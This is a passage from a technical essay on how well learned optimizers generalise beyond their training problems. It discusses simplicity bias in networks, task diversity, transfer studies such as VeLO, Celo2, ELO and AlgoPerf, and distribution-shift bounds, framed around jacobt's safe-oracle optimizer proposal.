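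With 10,000 training problems of the same kind, the rule would choose FSW instead. FSW's lead over Best Fit grows to about 330 points, and its code has about 190 characters, or 1,500 bits, so it loses at most 150 points for length. FSW would be the right choice for new problems from that source, but it would be the worst of the ten on the other collections.

### Domingos's objection and large neural networks

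In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued against reading Occam's razor as a law about accuracy. He held that we may prefer a simple model because it is easier to understand, but that simplicity doesn't make it more accurate than a complex model that fits the data equally well. The packing results are consistent with this view if "simple" means short code.

Neural networks seem to strengthen the case that simplicity isn't necessary for generalisation, because many have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. One reply is that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of simplicity, because a network with many parameters may still favour simple behaviour.

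*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested this on a network small enough to study thoroughly, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions from inputs to outputs. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, with about 2,000 parameters in total, and could express almost all of these functions.

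The researchers then set the parameters at random many times and recorded the resulting functions. Some functions came up far more often than others, and all of these had outputs that compressed well. If every function had been equally likely, nearly all of the results would have looked like random lists of 128 answers, and no function would have had a noticeable probability. In a separate experiment, they trained the network on part of a function and tested it on the rest. The network made more errors on more complex functions.

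A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when the right answer is simple, as it seems to be for most of the real datasets in the previous section.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) collects further evidence for this bias and finds it under many ways of choosing the initial parameters. It responds that Domingos's arguments mainly concern second-order effects, meaning that they may matter when choosing between two models that already predict fairly well but don't address why a network with so many parameters predicts well at all.

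The same paper describes a case where the bias disappears. In a "chaotic" network, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs. The paper proves that in the extreme case, random parameters make every function equally likely. The network can then do no better than guess on new inputs, by the prediction version of the no-free-lunch theorem. The program that defines such a network can be almost identical to the program for one that generalises well, and the number of parameters can be the same, but the two networks differ in which behaviours are likely.

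The Occam bound can take this into account if each function's share of the error probability equals the chance that random parameters produce that function. A function with a one-in-a-million chance then counts as 20 bits long, even though storing the network's 2,000 parameters at 32 bits each would take 64,000 bits. jacobt's penalty would count the stored parameters, so a short program like FSW could score better than a network with simple behaviour.

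The experiments above don't show that a neural network makes a safe optimizer, because they concern a network that answers one question at a time. A learned optimizer may act thousands of times in a row, with each step affecting the next. In Goldie and colleagues' tests, the learned optimizer that kept a memory of earlier steps did well in its training games but overfitted them, so any bias it had towards simple behaviour was too weak to prevent this.

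## How many training problems, and how varied

When an optimizer has overfitted a few training games, adding more helps only if the new games differ from the old ones in ways that matter. In the comments under *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, jacobt claimed that if the training problems were varied enough, only very general techniques could score well on them.

Near-copies of a problem add little evidence. For a single optimizer written beforehand, 1,000 independent problems limit the generalisation gap to about 0.04, with 95% confidence. If the 1,000 problems are instead 100 slightly altered copies of each of ten puzzles, and the optimizer scores the same on every copy of a puzzle, the limit rises to about 0.39.

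Copies of a puzzle also make storing its answer more worthwhile. Under jacobt's penalty, a line of 50 units loses 5 points, so it isn't worth adding to solve one puzzle. If the sample has 100 copies of that puzzle and the line solves them all, it can gain 100 points.

A narrow sample of training problems is a weakness only when the optimizer will face a wider range of problems. It would not matter if the future problems were copies of the same ten puzzles.

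### When a network stops memorising

A program can score well on varied problems by using one general method or by storing a separate method for each. Two experiments tested which a neural network learns. Both used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer receives solved examples of a task and predicts the answer to a new example without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Here the trained network is an optimizer in the wide sense, and each task is a problem.

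*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each task has eight hidden numbers. Each example has eight inputs and an output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The network sees up to 16 examples of a task and predicts each output before seeing it. The researchers trained networks on fixed sets of up to about a million tasks, with fresh examples each time, and tested them on new tasks.

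Each network was compared with two procedures. The first, a memoriser, keeps a list of all the training tasks and averages their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples so far. No procedure can do better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, is a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone. It is the best possible procedure for new tasks.

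With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Adding more examples of each task, while keeping the tasks the same, made the network more like the memoriser if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra examples made it more like ridge regression and improved its results on new tasks.

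The threshold was low compared with the space of possible tasks. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the count of hidden numbers, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that count.

This supports jacobt's hope that variety leads to general methods, but not the reason jacobt gave. The memoriser has the best training score for any finite number of tasks, so a search that always found the highest scorer would choose it, however varied the tasks were. The network became general because its training did not reach the best possible score.

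A length penalty could make up for this, because the memoriser has to store 262,144 numbers for 32,768 tasks, while ridge regression takes a few lines of code. But in the main experiment, the network would train on about 3,900 sequences of examples from each task. If the scorer counted each sequence as a separate problem, it would count the gain from storing a task about 3,900 times and the length penalty only once.

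The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally" new came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so their experiment tests the weakest version of jacobt's assumption.

### Variety from a single dataset

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) went further and tested on different kinds of pictures. They made their training tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixel values by a random formula and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might be labeled 7. The network had to work out from examples which label went with each mixed-up picture.

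Trained on few tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but this didn't help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned from the examples even when the task was new.

The procedure it learned also worked on other kinds of pictures. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of a network trained on the same examples by gradient descent. There are ten labels, so guessing gets about 10%.

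| Pictures | Procedure learned from digits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

All the training tasks came from one dataset and were near-copies by one standard, but the pixels were mixed and the labels shuffled, so the procedure could not rely on any particular pixel or label. This kind of variety is easy to produce, and it was enough for a procedure trained on digits to work on clothing.

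One drawback of a procedure that works for every mixture of pixels is that it can't use the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be related. When the researchers first passed the pictures through a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on the animals and vehicles rose to about 45%.

### Larger networks and harder training

A larger network can run a more complicated general procedure, but it can also memorise more. In the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, small networks never became general. A network's memory for tracking the current task mattered most, and it predicted success better than the number of parameters did. Raventós and colleagues found that a smaller network needed fewer tasks to become general, and its threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the main network made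 no difference.

They also tried AdamW's weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights and acts as a rough complexity penalty. It lowered the threshold, but the networks then performed worse.

More tasks can also make training harder. With many tasks, Kirsch and colleagues' networks went through a long period of almost no progress, and some were still stuck when training ended after 50,000 steps. Using more tasks in each step shortened this period. Making the sample less even, by using the same arrangement of labels for part of each step, also shortened it. The networks then memorised the common arrangement first and became general afterwards. A very varied set of problems may therefore favour general methods but make it hard for a search to start making progress.

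These thresholds are for artificial tasks that are easy to count. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure their variety. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains on several small image collections from different fields, which is closer to natural variety, and reports robust generalisation in three training set-ups.

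### A thousand problems for tuning optimizers

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied this question for ordinary neural-network optimizers in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020). They built TaskSet, a set of 1,162 problems, most of which involve training a small neural network. They designed 107 by hand and generated the rest within 12 families by randomly choosing details such as the network's structure and its data. The families include image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions.

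The researchers learned a list of settings for an existing update rule rather than a new rule. A user tries the settings in order and keeps whichever works best. To build such lists, the researchers took 1,000 random combinations of settings for each of five versions of Adam or a close relative and ran every combination on every problem from five random starting points, for a total of about 29 million training runs.

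For each run, they rescaled the loss so that the starting loss was 1 and the lowest loss any combination reached was 0, then averaged it over 10,000 steps. The first entry in the list is the combination with the best average over the training problems. Each later entry is the combination that most improves that average when each problem counts only its best result from any combination in the list.

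A list learned from half the problems found good settings for the other half in far fewer tries than random search. Metz and colleagues then found that results on held-out problems kept improving as they added training problems, and that it took more than 100 to get close to the best results. They found this surprising for something as simple as a list. The Occam bound requires many more problems. Each choice among 1,000 combinations takes about ten bits, so a list of ten needs about 3,600 problems to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

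Some problems were more informative than others. On about 100 problems, more than half the combinations did well, so adding more like these would do little to distinguish good lists from bad ones. On others, fewer than 1% of the combinations came close to the lowest loss.

Varying the network size helped too. A list learned on networks of one size worked best on networks of about that size and did steadily worse as the difference grew, but a list learned on a mixture of sizes did not. Metz and colleagues note, however, that with too much diversity nothing can be learned, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. The training problems should vary in the ways that future problems will, and any further variety may only make a good optimizer harder to find.

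### A learning rule discovered on games

In reinforcement learning, the training problems are environments, such as games. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that an automated search had discovered a new learning rule, the procedure a program uses to improve its play from experience. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), one version of the rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on Atari games and beat the rules people had designed. This score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is a human player's level.

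Codesota's *Disco57*, an entry on a benchmark-tracking site, lists the same 57 Atari games as both the training set and the test set. The 13.86 is therefore a training score, which by itself is little evidence of generalisation. Better evidence is that the rule also worked on three benchmarks not used to discover it: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a complicated dungeon game.

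The researchers also produced Disco103 from a larger and more diverse set of environments, and it was even stronger. The Google DeepMind team suggests on its project page, *disco rl*, that automated methods which scale with data and compute may lead the design of such rules in the future. Disco103's result fits jacobt's claim, but the number and variety of environments increased together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

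### Generating problems instead of collecting them

Collecting a thousand real problems takes a lot of work, but a generator can produce millions. *POP* (Kobiolka, Frey and colleagues, 2026) trained an optimizer on 1.6 million different generated functions, which took about ten hours on one chip. Each function has two inputs and mixes a smooth bowl with random waves. The optimizer is given ten random points, starts from the best of them and takes 40 steps. At every step, it sets the step size for each input separately. During training, it earned a reward whenever it found a new lowest value.

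It beat the standard methods on new functions from the same generator, including functions with up to 32 inputs. It also had the best average rank of nine methods on 47 well-known benchmark functions with one to six inputs, but its lead over five of the other methods was not statistically significant. Those five included VeLO, a learned optimizer trained on thousands of neural-network tasks. The other methods also ran with their default settings.

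POP came second when Kobiolka and colleagues measured how far each method's best value was from the true minimum, as a share of the function's whole range. After 100 steps, TPE, which builds a statistical model of where good values are likely to be, was closer on average. A method can have the best average rank and still do worse on this measure if it does badly on a few functions. Those failures matter to someone who doesn't know which kind of function they have.

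A generator varies only the features its designer thought to vary. POP's functions differ mainly in how much of the mixture is bowl, how smooth the waves are and how high they rise. All of them are smooth, and the optimizer receives exact values and gradients, so the training included no noisy measurements and no yes-or-no choices like those in jacobt's subset-sum problem. The optimizer also needs to know each input's range in advance. Kobiolka and colleagues leave training neural networks to future work because it would need a generator that better reflects how real losses behave.

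They also argue that random waves can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. But a generator may produce some of these functions too rarely for them to affect the training. For example, it would hardly ever produce a nearly flat function with one narrow dip.

Kirsch and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by transforming real pictures, which kept some of the structure of real data. But the tasks varied only in how the pixels were mixed and the labels shuffled.

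### Testing on whole families

Designers often test an optimizer on individual problems withheld from a collection, but this can make the sample look more varied than it is. In *Tune My Adam, Please!* (2025), Athanasiadis, Adriaensen and colleagues trained a network on 878 TaskSet problems to predict how a training run would continue, so that a tuning program could give up on bad settings early. On 12 other TaskSet problems, the program found equally good settings with about a fifth as much training as it needed with a rival predictor, which had learned only from artificially generated curves. But all 12 problems involved classifying film reviews with recurrent networks, and the 878 included dozens of other text-classification problems that used such networks. On problems from outside TaskSet, the new predictor led at first, but the rival overtook it when the tuning program was allowed more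 training.

A stricter test is to leave a whole family of problems out of training. Metz and colleagues learned a list without any recurrent networks and tested it only on recurrent networks. They did the same with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. In both cases, the list needed about a tenth as many tries as random search and did almost as well as a list learned from the withheld family. The comparison with a list learned from the withheld family is useful because a low score on a new family might only mean that the family is hard. If the list learned from that family does much better, the original training problems probably lacked something needed for that family.

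*An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on tasks with several degrees of similarity to the training data. The collection has 3,095 tasks, most of which involve choosing settings for machine-learning programs, but 91.4% of all the tasks come from two sources. An optimizer that scored 1 on every task from those two sources and 0 on every other task would average 0.914, so the overall average is a poor measure of performance on the other tasks.

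Klein and colleagues trained networks to imitate six existing optimizers. The networks often imitated them closely on new tasks where the settings to choose were familiar, and on one set of settings from a large source that was withheld from training. They were less close on unfamiliar mathematical functions. On a family of forecasting problems absent from training, the networks followed the originals less closely along the way but reached similar final results. The researchers measured imitation, so a good result means only that a network did about as well as the optimizer it copied.

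A designer could use such tests to find out whether a sample needs more problems or more variety. One test is to spread the same number of problems over more families. If scores on withheld families rise, the sample was too narrow. Another is to add problems to the existing families. If scores rise on new problems from those families but not on withheld families, the designer should look for new families instead.

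Another check, based on the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, is to train for longer on the same problems. If results on new problems get worse, the optimizer may be memorising, and the sample may need a larger number of distinct problems.

These tests need many families, because each family is only one draw from the wider source. If we tested one finished optimizer on 12 independent families, then at 95% confidence its expected score on a new family could still be up to 0.35 below its average on those 12. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 150 families, the same number as the single held-out problems needed earlier.

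The designer also has to decide what counts as a family. Recurrent networks and image classifiers are separate families in TaskSet, but an optimizer trains both by following gradients. For the uses jacobt had in mind, a fair test would select an optimizer on proofs and software and then score it on protein folding. None of these experiments held out problems that different from the training problems.

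## New problems that are larger, longer or of another kind

When the training problems and the new ones come from different sources, the sampling guarantees need an extra term for the distance between those sources. For most of the uses jacobt had in mind, that term is large enough to make the guarantee useless.

### A bound for two sources

Let P be the distribution of training problems and Q the distribution of new ones. The total variation distance T between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no problem can come from both.

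If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving from P to Q can lower an optimizer's expected score by at most T. The move takes a total probability of T away from some problems and gives it to others. In the worst case, the optimizer scored 1 on all the problems that became rarer and 0 on all those that became more common. Adding this to the Occam bound, we find that with probability at least 1 − d, every program satisfies

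expected score on new problems ≥ training average − √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2N)) − T.

More training problems shrink the square root but have no effect on T.

Suppose 90% of the training source consists of scheduling problems and 10% of packing problems, and the new source has 70% and 30%. Then T is 0.2, so an optimizer with an expected score of 0.95 on the training source will average at least 0.75 on the new one. We can raise this bound to 0.85, because neither kind of problem has become more than three times as common, so the average shortfall of 0.05 can at most triple.

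Neither calculation helps if the training source could never produce the new problems. If every training problem involves a network with fewer than 10,000 weights and the new network has a billion, T is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, however similar the networks are in other ways.

We could replace T with a distance that ignores harmless differences. One option is the largest change in expected score, from the sample problems to the new ones, for any program we might select. This may be small for a family of algorithms with one or two settings. But jacobt's search covers all programs, including a short one that solves small problems and fails on large ones, and that program's expected score could change by nearly 1.

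Measuring such a distance also requires scores on problems from the new source. Anyone who has enough of those problems can test the finished optimizer on them without using the training source.

### Size, running time and kind

New problems can be larger than the training problems, need longer runs, or be of another kind. In the subset-sum example, a full search that works well on six items can run out of steps on fourteen.

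In the 2012 design, the time limit doubles after every failed attempt at self-improvement, so it is about a thousand times longer after ten failures. A program that keeps every answer it has tried might work well for a million steps but run out of memory at a billion.

In network training, each update starts from the result of the one before, so small faults can build up. If a rule makes the weights grow by 0.1% at each step, they grow by only 17% over 160 steps, which may do no harm. Over 50,000 steps, they grow by a factor of more than 10^21.

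### VeLO and thousands of training tasks

In 2022, Luke Metz and other researchers introduced VeLO, a learned optimizer meant for any neural network. They trained it on thousands of tasks, including image classifiers, language models and autoencoders, and gradually made the tasks larger and the runs longer. Training took about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's TPU chips can do in a month. They reported that VeLO had no settings to adjust and that, on half of their test tasks, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate.

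Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four problems from a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting the properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with five standard rules at default settings, measuring how long each took to reach one target on the training data and another on validation data, which the network had not trained on. In the table, a score of 1 would mean the optimizer was fastest on all four problems.

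| Optimizer | Speed to training target | Speed to validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam reached the training target on all four problems, while VeLO reached it on only one. VeLO did best on the validation targets, although it had been trained to lower training loss. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this was partly because VeLO fitted the training data less closely. On several of the problems, fitting that data too closely harms results on new data. VeLO's steps also take longer, so it made fewer of them in the time allowed.

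When every optimizer ran for the same number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss but the highest validation loss on the molecule problem. On the photographs, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was the lowest.

VeLO also requires the user to state in advance how many steps the run will take, and its results depended on that number. When the user gave the full number, VeLO missed the training target for advertisements. With 75% of that number, it reached that target but missed the one for molecules.

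With only four problems, an average of scores between 0 and 1 could be off by about 0.6 at 95% confidence, even if the problems were drawn independently from those people care about. But four are enough to cast doubt on the claim that VeLO was faster in general. Rezk and colleagues note that its best results came from a test set that more closely resembled its training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues later found that VeLO did not generalize to language models with more than 600 million parameters, and that it stalled at low scores when training programs to play Atari games.

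### Normalised updates and a separate step size

Moudgil and colleagues trained their optimizer, Celo2, for only 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with tiny pictures. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in those tasks. The run stayed stable, and they report a lower loss than with tuned AdamW.

Part of the explanation is that Celo2 learns less than VeLO does. For each layer, its small network proposes an update u, which is a list of changes to the weights. Celo2 divides the whole list by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). In the basic version, the change to the weights w is

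change in w = −s × (u / rms(u) + λw),

where s is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, as in Lion's formula.

Suppose the network outputs 3, −1 and 2 for a layer with three weights. Dividing these by their root mean square, about 2.16, gives a normalised update of 1.39, −0.46 and 0.93. Outputs of 0.003, −0.001 and 0.002 would give the same update. The learned network therefore controls only the relative sizes and signs of the changes. If its outputs are a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar problem, they do no harm as long as their proportions are right.

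With Celo2, the user chooses the learning rate for each new problem, and a fixed schedule lowers it during the run. An earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. The right step size depends heavily on the problem's size and length, so Celo2 works on larger problems partly because it no longer learns how to set the step size, which was the part that carried over worst.

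### Training or the designers' choices

The full version of Celo2 uses more from hand-designed rules. It applies AdamW to biases and similar weights, and processes its updates to weight matrices as Muon does. Muon is a recent rule that takes a running average of gradients and adjusts it so that no single direction dominates the update.

This allows a fairly direct test of what the learned part adds. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in the input to that adjustment. The variant uses the learned network's output, while Muon uses the running average. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the variant ended with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. The variant was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned network, trained for hours on tiny pictures, had almost no advantage over a simple average. Standard Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

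Moudgil and colleagues also tested the basic version, which uses the learned rule for every weight, on a language model with 30 million parameters.

| Version | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Normalised updates, varied training | 3.812 |
| No normalisation | 3.961 |
| Normalisation added only after training | 3.992 |
| Normalised updates, no added variety in training | 4.417 |

The added variety came from multiplying the weights of the training networks by random amounts, which changes the gradients the optimizer receives. Leaving this out did four times as much damage as leaving out normalisation. Training therefore mattered, although people decided how to vary the problems. Normalisation helped only when it was present during training, so it isn't a safeguard that works with any learned rule.

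The designers chose the optimizer's design partly by comparing versions on that same 30-million-parameter language model, although the four picture tasks used for training included no language modelling. The results on larger language models are therefore weaker evidence of transfer from pictures to text, though they are still evidence of transfer to a larger size.

A newer training method makes it easier to separate the two influences. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, call the method ELO and use it on the same four picture tasks. It changes the training in two ways:

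- Most practice runs start from the best point of an earlier run instead of from the beginning, so the optimizer gets more practice at the later stages, where failures are common.
- At first, the optimizer learns to imitate a hand-designed rule. The training then gradually shifts to rewarding low loss, which lets the optimizer improve on the rule it copied.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to a plain learned optimizer without normalised updates. They then used the resulting optimizers to train a vision transformer and ResNet-50, an older type of network, to classify ImageNet images.

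| Optimizer | Usual training: ResNet-50 | Usual training: transformer | ELO: ResNet-50 | ELO: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 65.3% | 32.1% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

AdamW reached 75.8% and 74.0%. The choice of design changed the transformer result by almost 44 percentage points with the usual training, but by about one with ELO. So an optimizer can transfer well without Celo2's design if it is trained well enough.

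But people also contributed a lot to ELO's training, because the plain network began by copying Adam and Celo2 began by copying Muon, both hand-designed optimizers. Copying alone made the training stable and greatly improved results on a language model. Restarting from later points without copying made the training unstable, and the resulting optimizers transferred poorly.

An automatic search like the one jacobt proposes could plausibly find some of these devices itself. Normalisation takes only a line of code, and the search behind Lion found something similar, since Lion's sign function also discards the size of the gradient. The learning rate is harder to leave to the search, because the right value changes with each new problem. Celo2 and ELO leave that choice to the user.

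### Where size still causes trouble

Celo2 trained by ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW, but Muon did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed rules do. They also used the smaller models to decide which rule to imitate and how often to restart from a later point, so the results on those models are a less independent test.

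Neural networks that plan delivery routes also tend to do well with as many stops as their training examples had, and worse as the number grows. Part of the reason is that stops in a fixed area lie closer together when there are more of them. If n stops are placed at random in a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a stop to its nearest neighbour is about 1/(2√n). This is 0.05 for 100 stops and 0.005 for 10,000, so a network trained on 100 stops and tested on 10,000 would have to handle nearest-neighbour distances about a tenth as long as those in its training examples.

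A designer can reduce the problem by showing the network only the nearby stops and enlarging that area to the usual scale. As with Celo2's normalised updates, the designer has to know which quantity to rescale. Even with rescaling, good choices among nearby stops can add up to a poor route.

### Runs hundreds of times longer

Celo2 was trained on runs of up to 2,000 steps and then used to train an image classifier for 50,000. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* reports a much larger increase in run length. Its optimizer was trained in less than one GPU-hour, on 160-step runs with four networks of fewer than 10,000 parameters. It was then used to train a small version of the language model BERT for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many as in the runs it was trained on.

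The design makes large errors less likely. The optimizer stores averages of past gradients from different periods, such as the latest step, the two before it and the four before those. At each step, it sets the weight of each average and the size of the update. The weights can't be negative, so every update follows a mixture of past gradient directions.

On the BERT model, the learned rule ended with a loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. But its stored averages covered the whole run, whereas in training they had covered only 63 steps. With the original 63 steps, the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The rule therefore still worked on a much longer run, but it needed longer averages to beat Adam. It could use these without retraining, which is a useful kind of transfer.

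On a small GPT model, the learned optimizer reached a loss of 4.250, against 4.268 for Adam. Adam ran at its default settings in both comparisons, and it updated the input and output layers in the learned optimizer's runs. When the learned optimizer updated every layer of the GPT model, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. The results are good evidence that the learned optimizer stays stable over long runs, but weaker evidence that it is better than a tuned standard optimizer.

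### Small changes to familiar problems

The AlgoPerf competition tested optimizers on changed problems that the optimizers' designers had not seen. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of the 18 submissions, which came from 10 teams. Each entry also had to train networks on eight known problems, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Under one set of rules, the organisers tried five settings per problem and counted the fastest. Under the other, the optimizer ran without outside tuning.

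The organisers also created six held-out variants of the known problems after the teams had submitted their code. If an entry missed the target on a variant, or took more than four times as long as the fastest valid entry, it also lost its score on the original problem. Entries lost nine scores this way.

| Original problem | Entries that lost their score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | Cyclic LR, Generalized Adam, NadamP, tuned Schedule Free AdamW, and the organisers' baseline | Over four times slower than the fastest on the variant |
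| Medical scans | Schedule Free Prodigy | The same |
| Translation | CASPR Adaptive | An error before the first test |
| Advertisements and translation (two scores) | NadamW Sequential, without outside tuning | Over four times slower than the fastest on the variants |

In eight of the nine cases, the entry did reach the target on the variant, but the change slowed some optimizers much more than others. On the molecule problem, for example, Generalized Adam used 31% of the time allowed on the original and 64% on the variant, while CASPR Adaptive used 12% on both.

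The winner with outside tuning, a version of an algorithm called Distributed Shampoo, lost no scores on the variants, and neither did the winner without outside tuning, another version of Schedule Free AdamW. The Distributed Shampoo entry used 18% of the time on the original molecule problem and 19% on the variant. Kasimbeg and colleagues call the top entries surprisingly robust. Ignoring the variants would have made only two entries swap places in the rankings.

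But the variants were mild. They kept the same general task and changed details such as the activation function, which transforms the signals between a network's layers, or the way the network rescales those signals. Some were easier than the originals. Distributed Shampoo, for example, reliably trained the variant of one image classifier but not the original. The competition is good evidence that a well-made optimizer can still work after small changes to a network, but it doesn't show what would happen on a new kind of problem.

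Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing the six variants with one or two entirely new problems, mainly to save work. The new problems would also be a stricter test of generalisation if the organisers kept them secret until the teams had submitted their code.

### Choosing an optimizer for unfamiliar functions

Another approach is to learn which existing optimizer to use on each problem. The selector in *Per-run Algorithm Selection with Warm-starting using Trajectory-based Features* (Kostovska, Jankovic and colleagues, 2022) first runs one standard optimizer briefly, for example for 150 trial answers on a function with five inputs. It uses the results to predict how well each of six optimizers would do from that point, then switches to the one with the best prediction.

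Researchers trained a selector to choose among six optimizers, using BBOB, a standard collection of 24 mathematical test functions. Each function has many versions, made by shifting or rotating it. On new versions of the same 24 functions, the selector did almost as well as always picking the best of the six optimizers for each function. But a selector trained on BBOB did not carry over to functions from another collection, Nevergrad. The original researchers attributed this to the low similarity between the two collections, according to *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, 2026).

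The way Kostovska and colleagues prepared the data may have made this worse. For one version of the selector, they reduced 9,444 measurements of the optimizer's behavior to the 129 that were most useful for telling which of the 24 functions it was working on. Those measurements are well suited to recognizing a familiar function and matching it to an optimizer, but they may be of little use on a function that isn't among the 24.

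van der Schelling and colleagues tried to build a selector that would transfer better. Theirs can switch repeatedly between four optimizers, and it also decides how long to run each one before choosing again. They trained it on 100 problems based on BBOB, including noisy functions and functions hidden in spaces with up to 1,024 inputs. On 100 held-out problems from the same collections, it beat each of the four optimizers at all but the shortest running times.

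Results on three other collections were mixed. The selector eventually beat all four optimizers on the CEC 2005 functions, but on CEC 2017 and CEC 2013 it only matched a schedule that picked optimizers at random. Van der Schelling and colleagues explain that there was little to gain on those two collections, because one optimizer was already close to the best choice on every problem. That is plausible, but it means the results on these collections can't show whether what the selector had learned carried over, only that using it did no serious harm.

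Its results on entirely different problems were more encouraging. On random quadratic functions, it selected the best optimizer and kept using it. When training small classifiers, it started with a poor choice but recovered. It was also faster than any single optimizer at tuning Adam's settings.

In all these tests, the selector had information that it wouldn't have in practice. Part of its input is the current loss relative to the lowest possible loss on that problem, or to the researchers' best estimate of it. On a new practical problem, nobody knows this minimum, so somebody would have to guess it, and a bad guess could make the selector choose badly.

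Van der Schelling and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison, *MetaBox-v2*, in which several learned methods failed on test problems from new sources, while classical algorithms continued to perform well.

### When new problems are also harder

A low score on new problems doesn't always mean an optimizer has failed to generalize. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, reported the same month that in the official fixed-budget run, the model solved only 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

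Greater difficulty alone could produce these scores, so they don't show that the model learned to solve test problems but not real ones. Suppose we could measure each problem by the amount of searching it takes, and the model solved every problem below some limit and none above it. If 97.6% of the Tier 4 problems and only 2 of the 68 open ones were below the limit, the model would get exactly these scores, even though its methods worked equally well on problems of the same difficulty from either set.

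The open problems are probably harder. Someone had already solved every FrontierMath problem before it went into the test. The 68 Erdős problems were still unsolved after mathematicians had solved the easier ones. The fixed budget also matters more for harder problems, because the model may need more attempts than the budget allows.

To separate the two explanations, we would need new problems in the style of Erdős that are about as hard as those in Tier 4. We could use problems that mathematicians solved only after the model's training data ended, and roughly estimate their difficulty from how long mathematicians took to solve them. If the model did much worse on these than on equally hard FrontierMath problems, difficulty could not explain the gap.

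## Selecting many times on the same problems

An optimizer that won a search will usually score lower on new problems than it did in the search, even if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems and are no harder. jacobt's loop scores all candidates on the same fixed set of problems, so the scores don't show whether the winner is a better optimizer or was lucky on those problems. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns of the same problem in prediction. If people try many models on one test set and choose the one with the smallest error, that figure understates the model's true error, "sometimes substantially".

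### How lucky the winner is

Suppose that M candidates are all equally good, and that each one's training average differs from its expected score by a random error. With enough problems, these errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let Z be a candidate's error measured in standard errors, the typical size of such an error. Then for any positive number t,

e^(t × E[largest Z]) ≤ E[e^(t × largest Z)] ≤ M × e^(t²/2),

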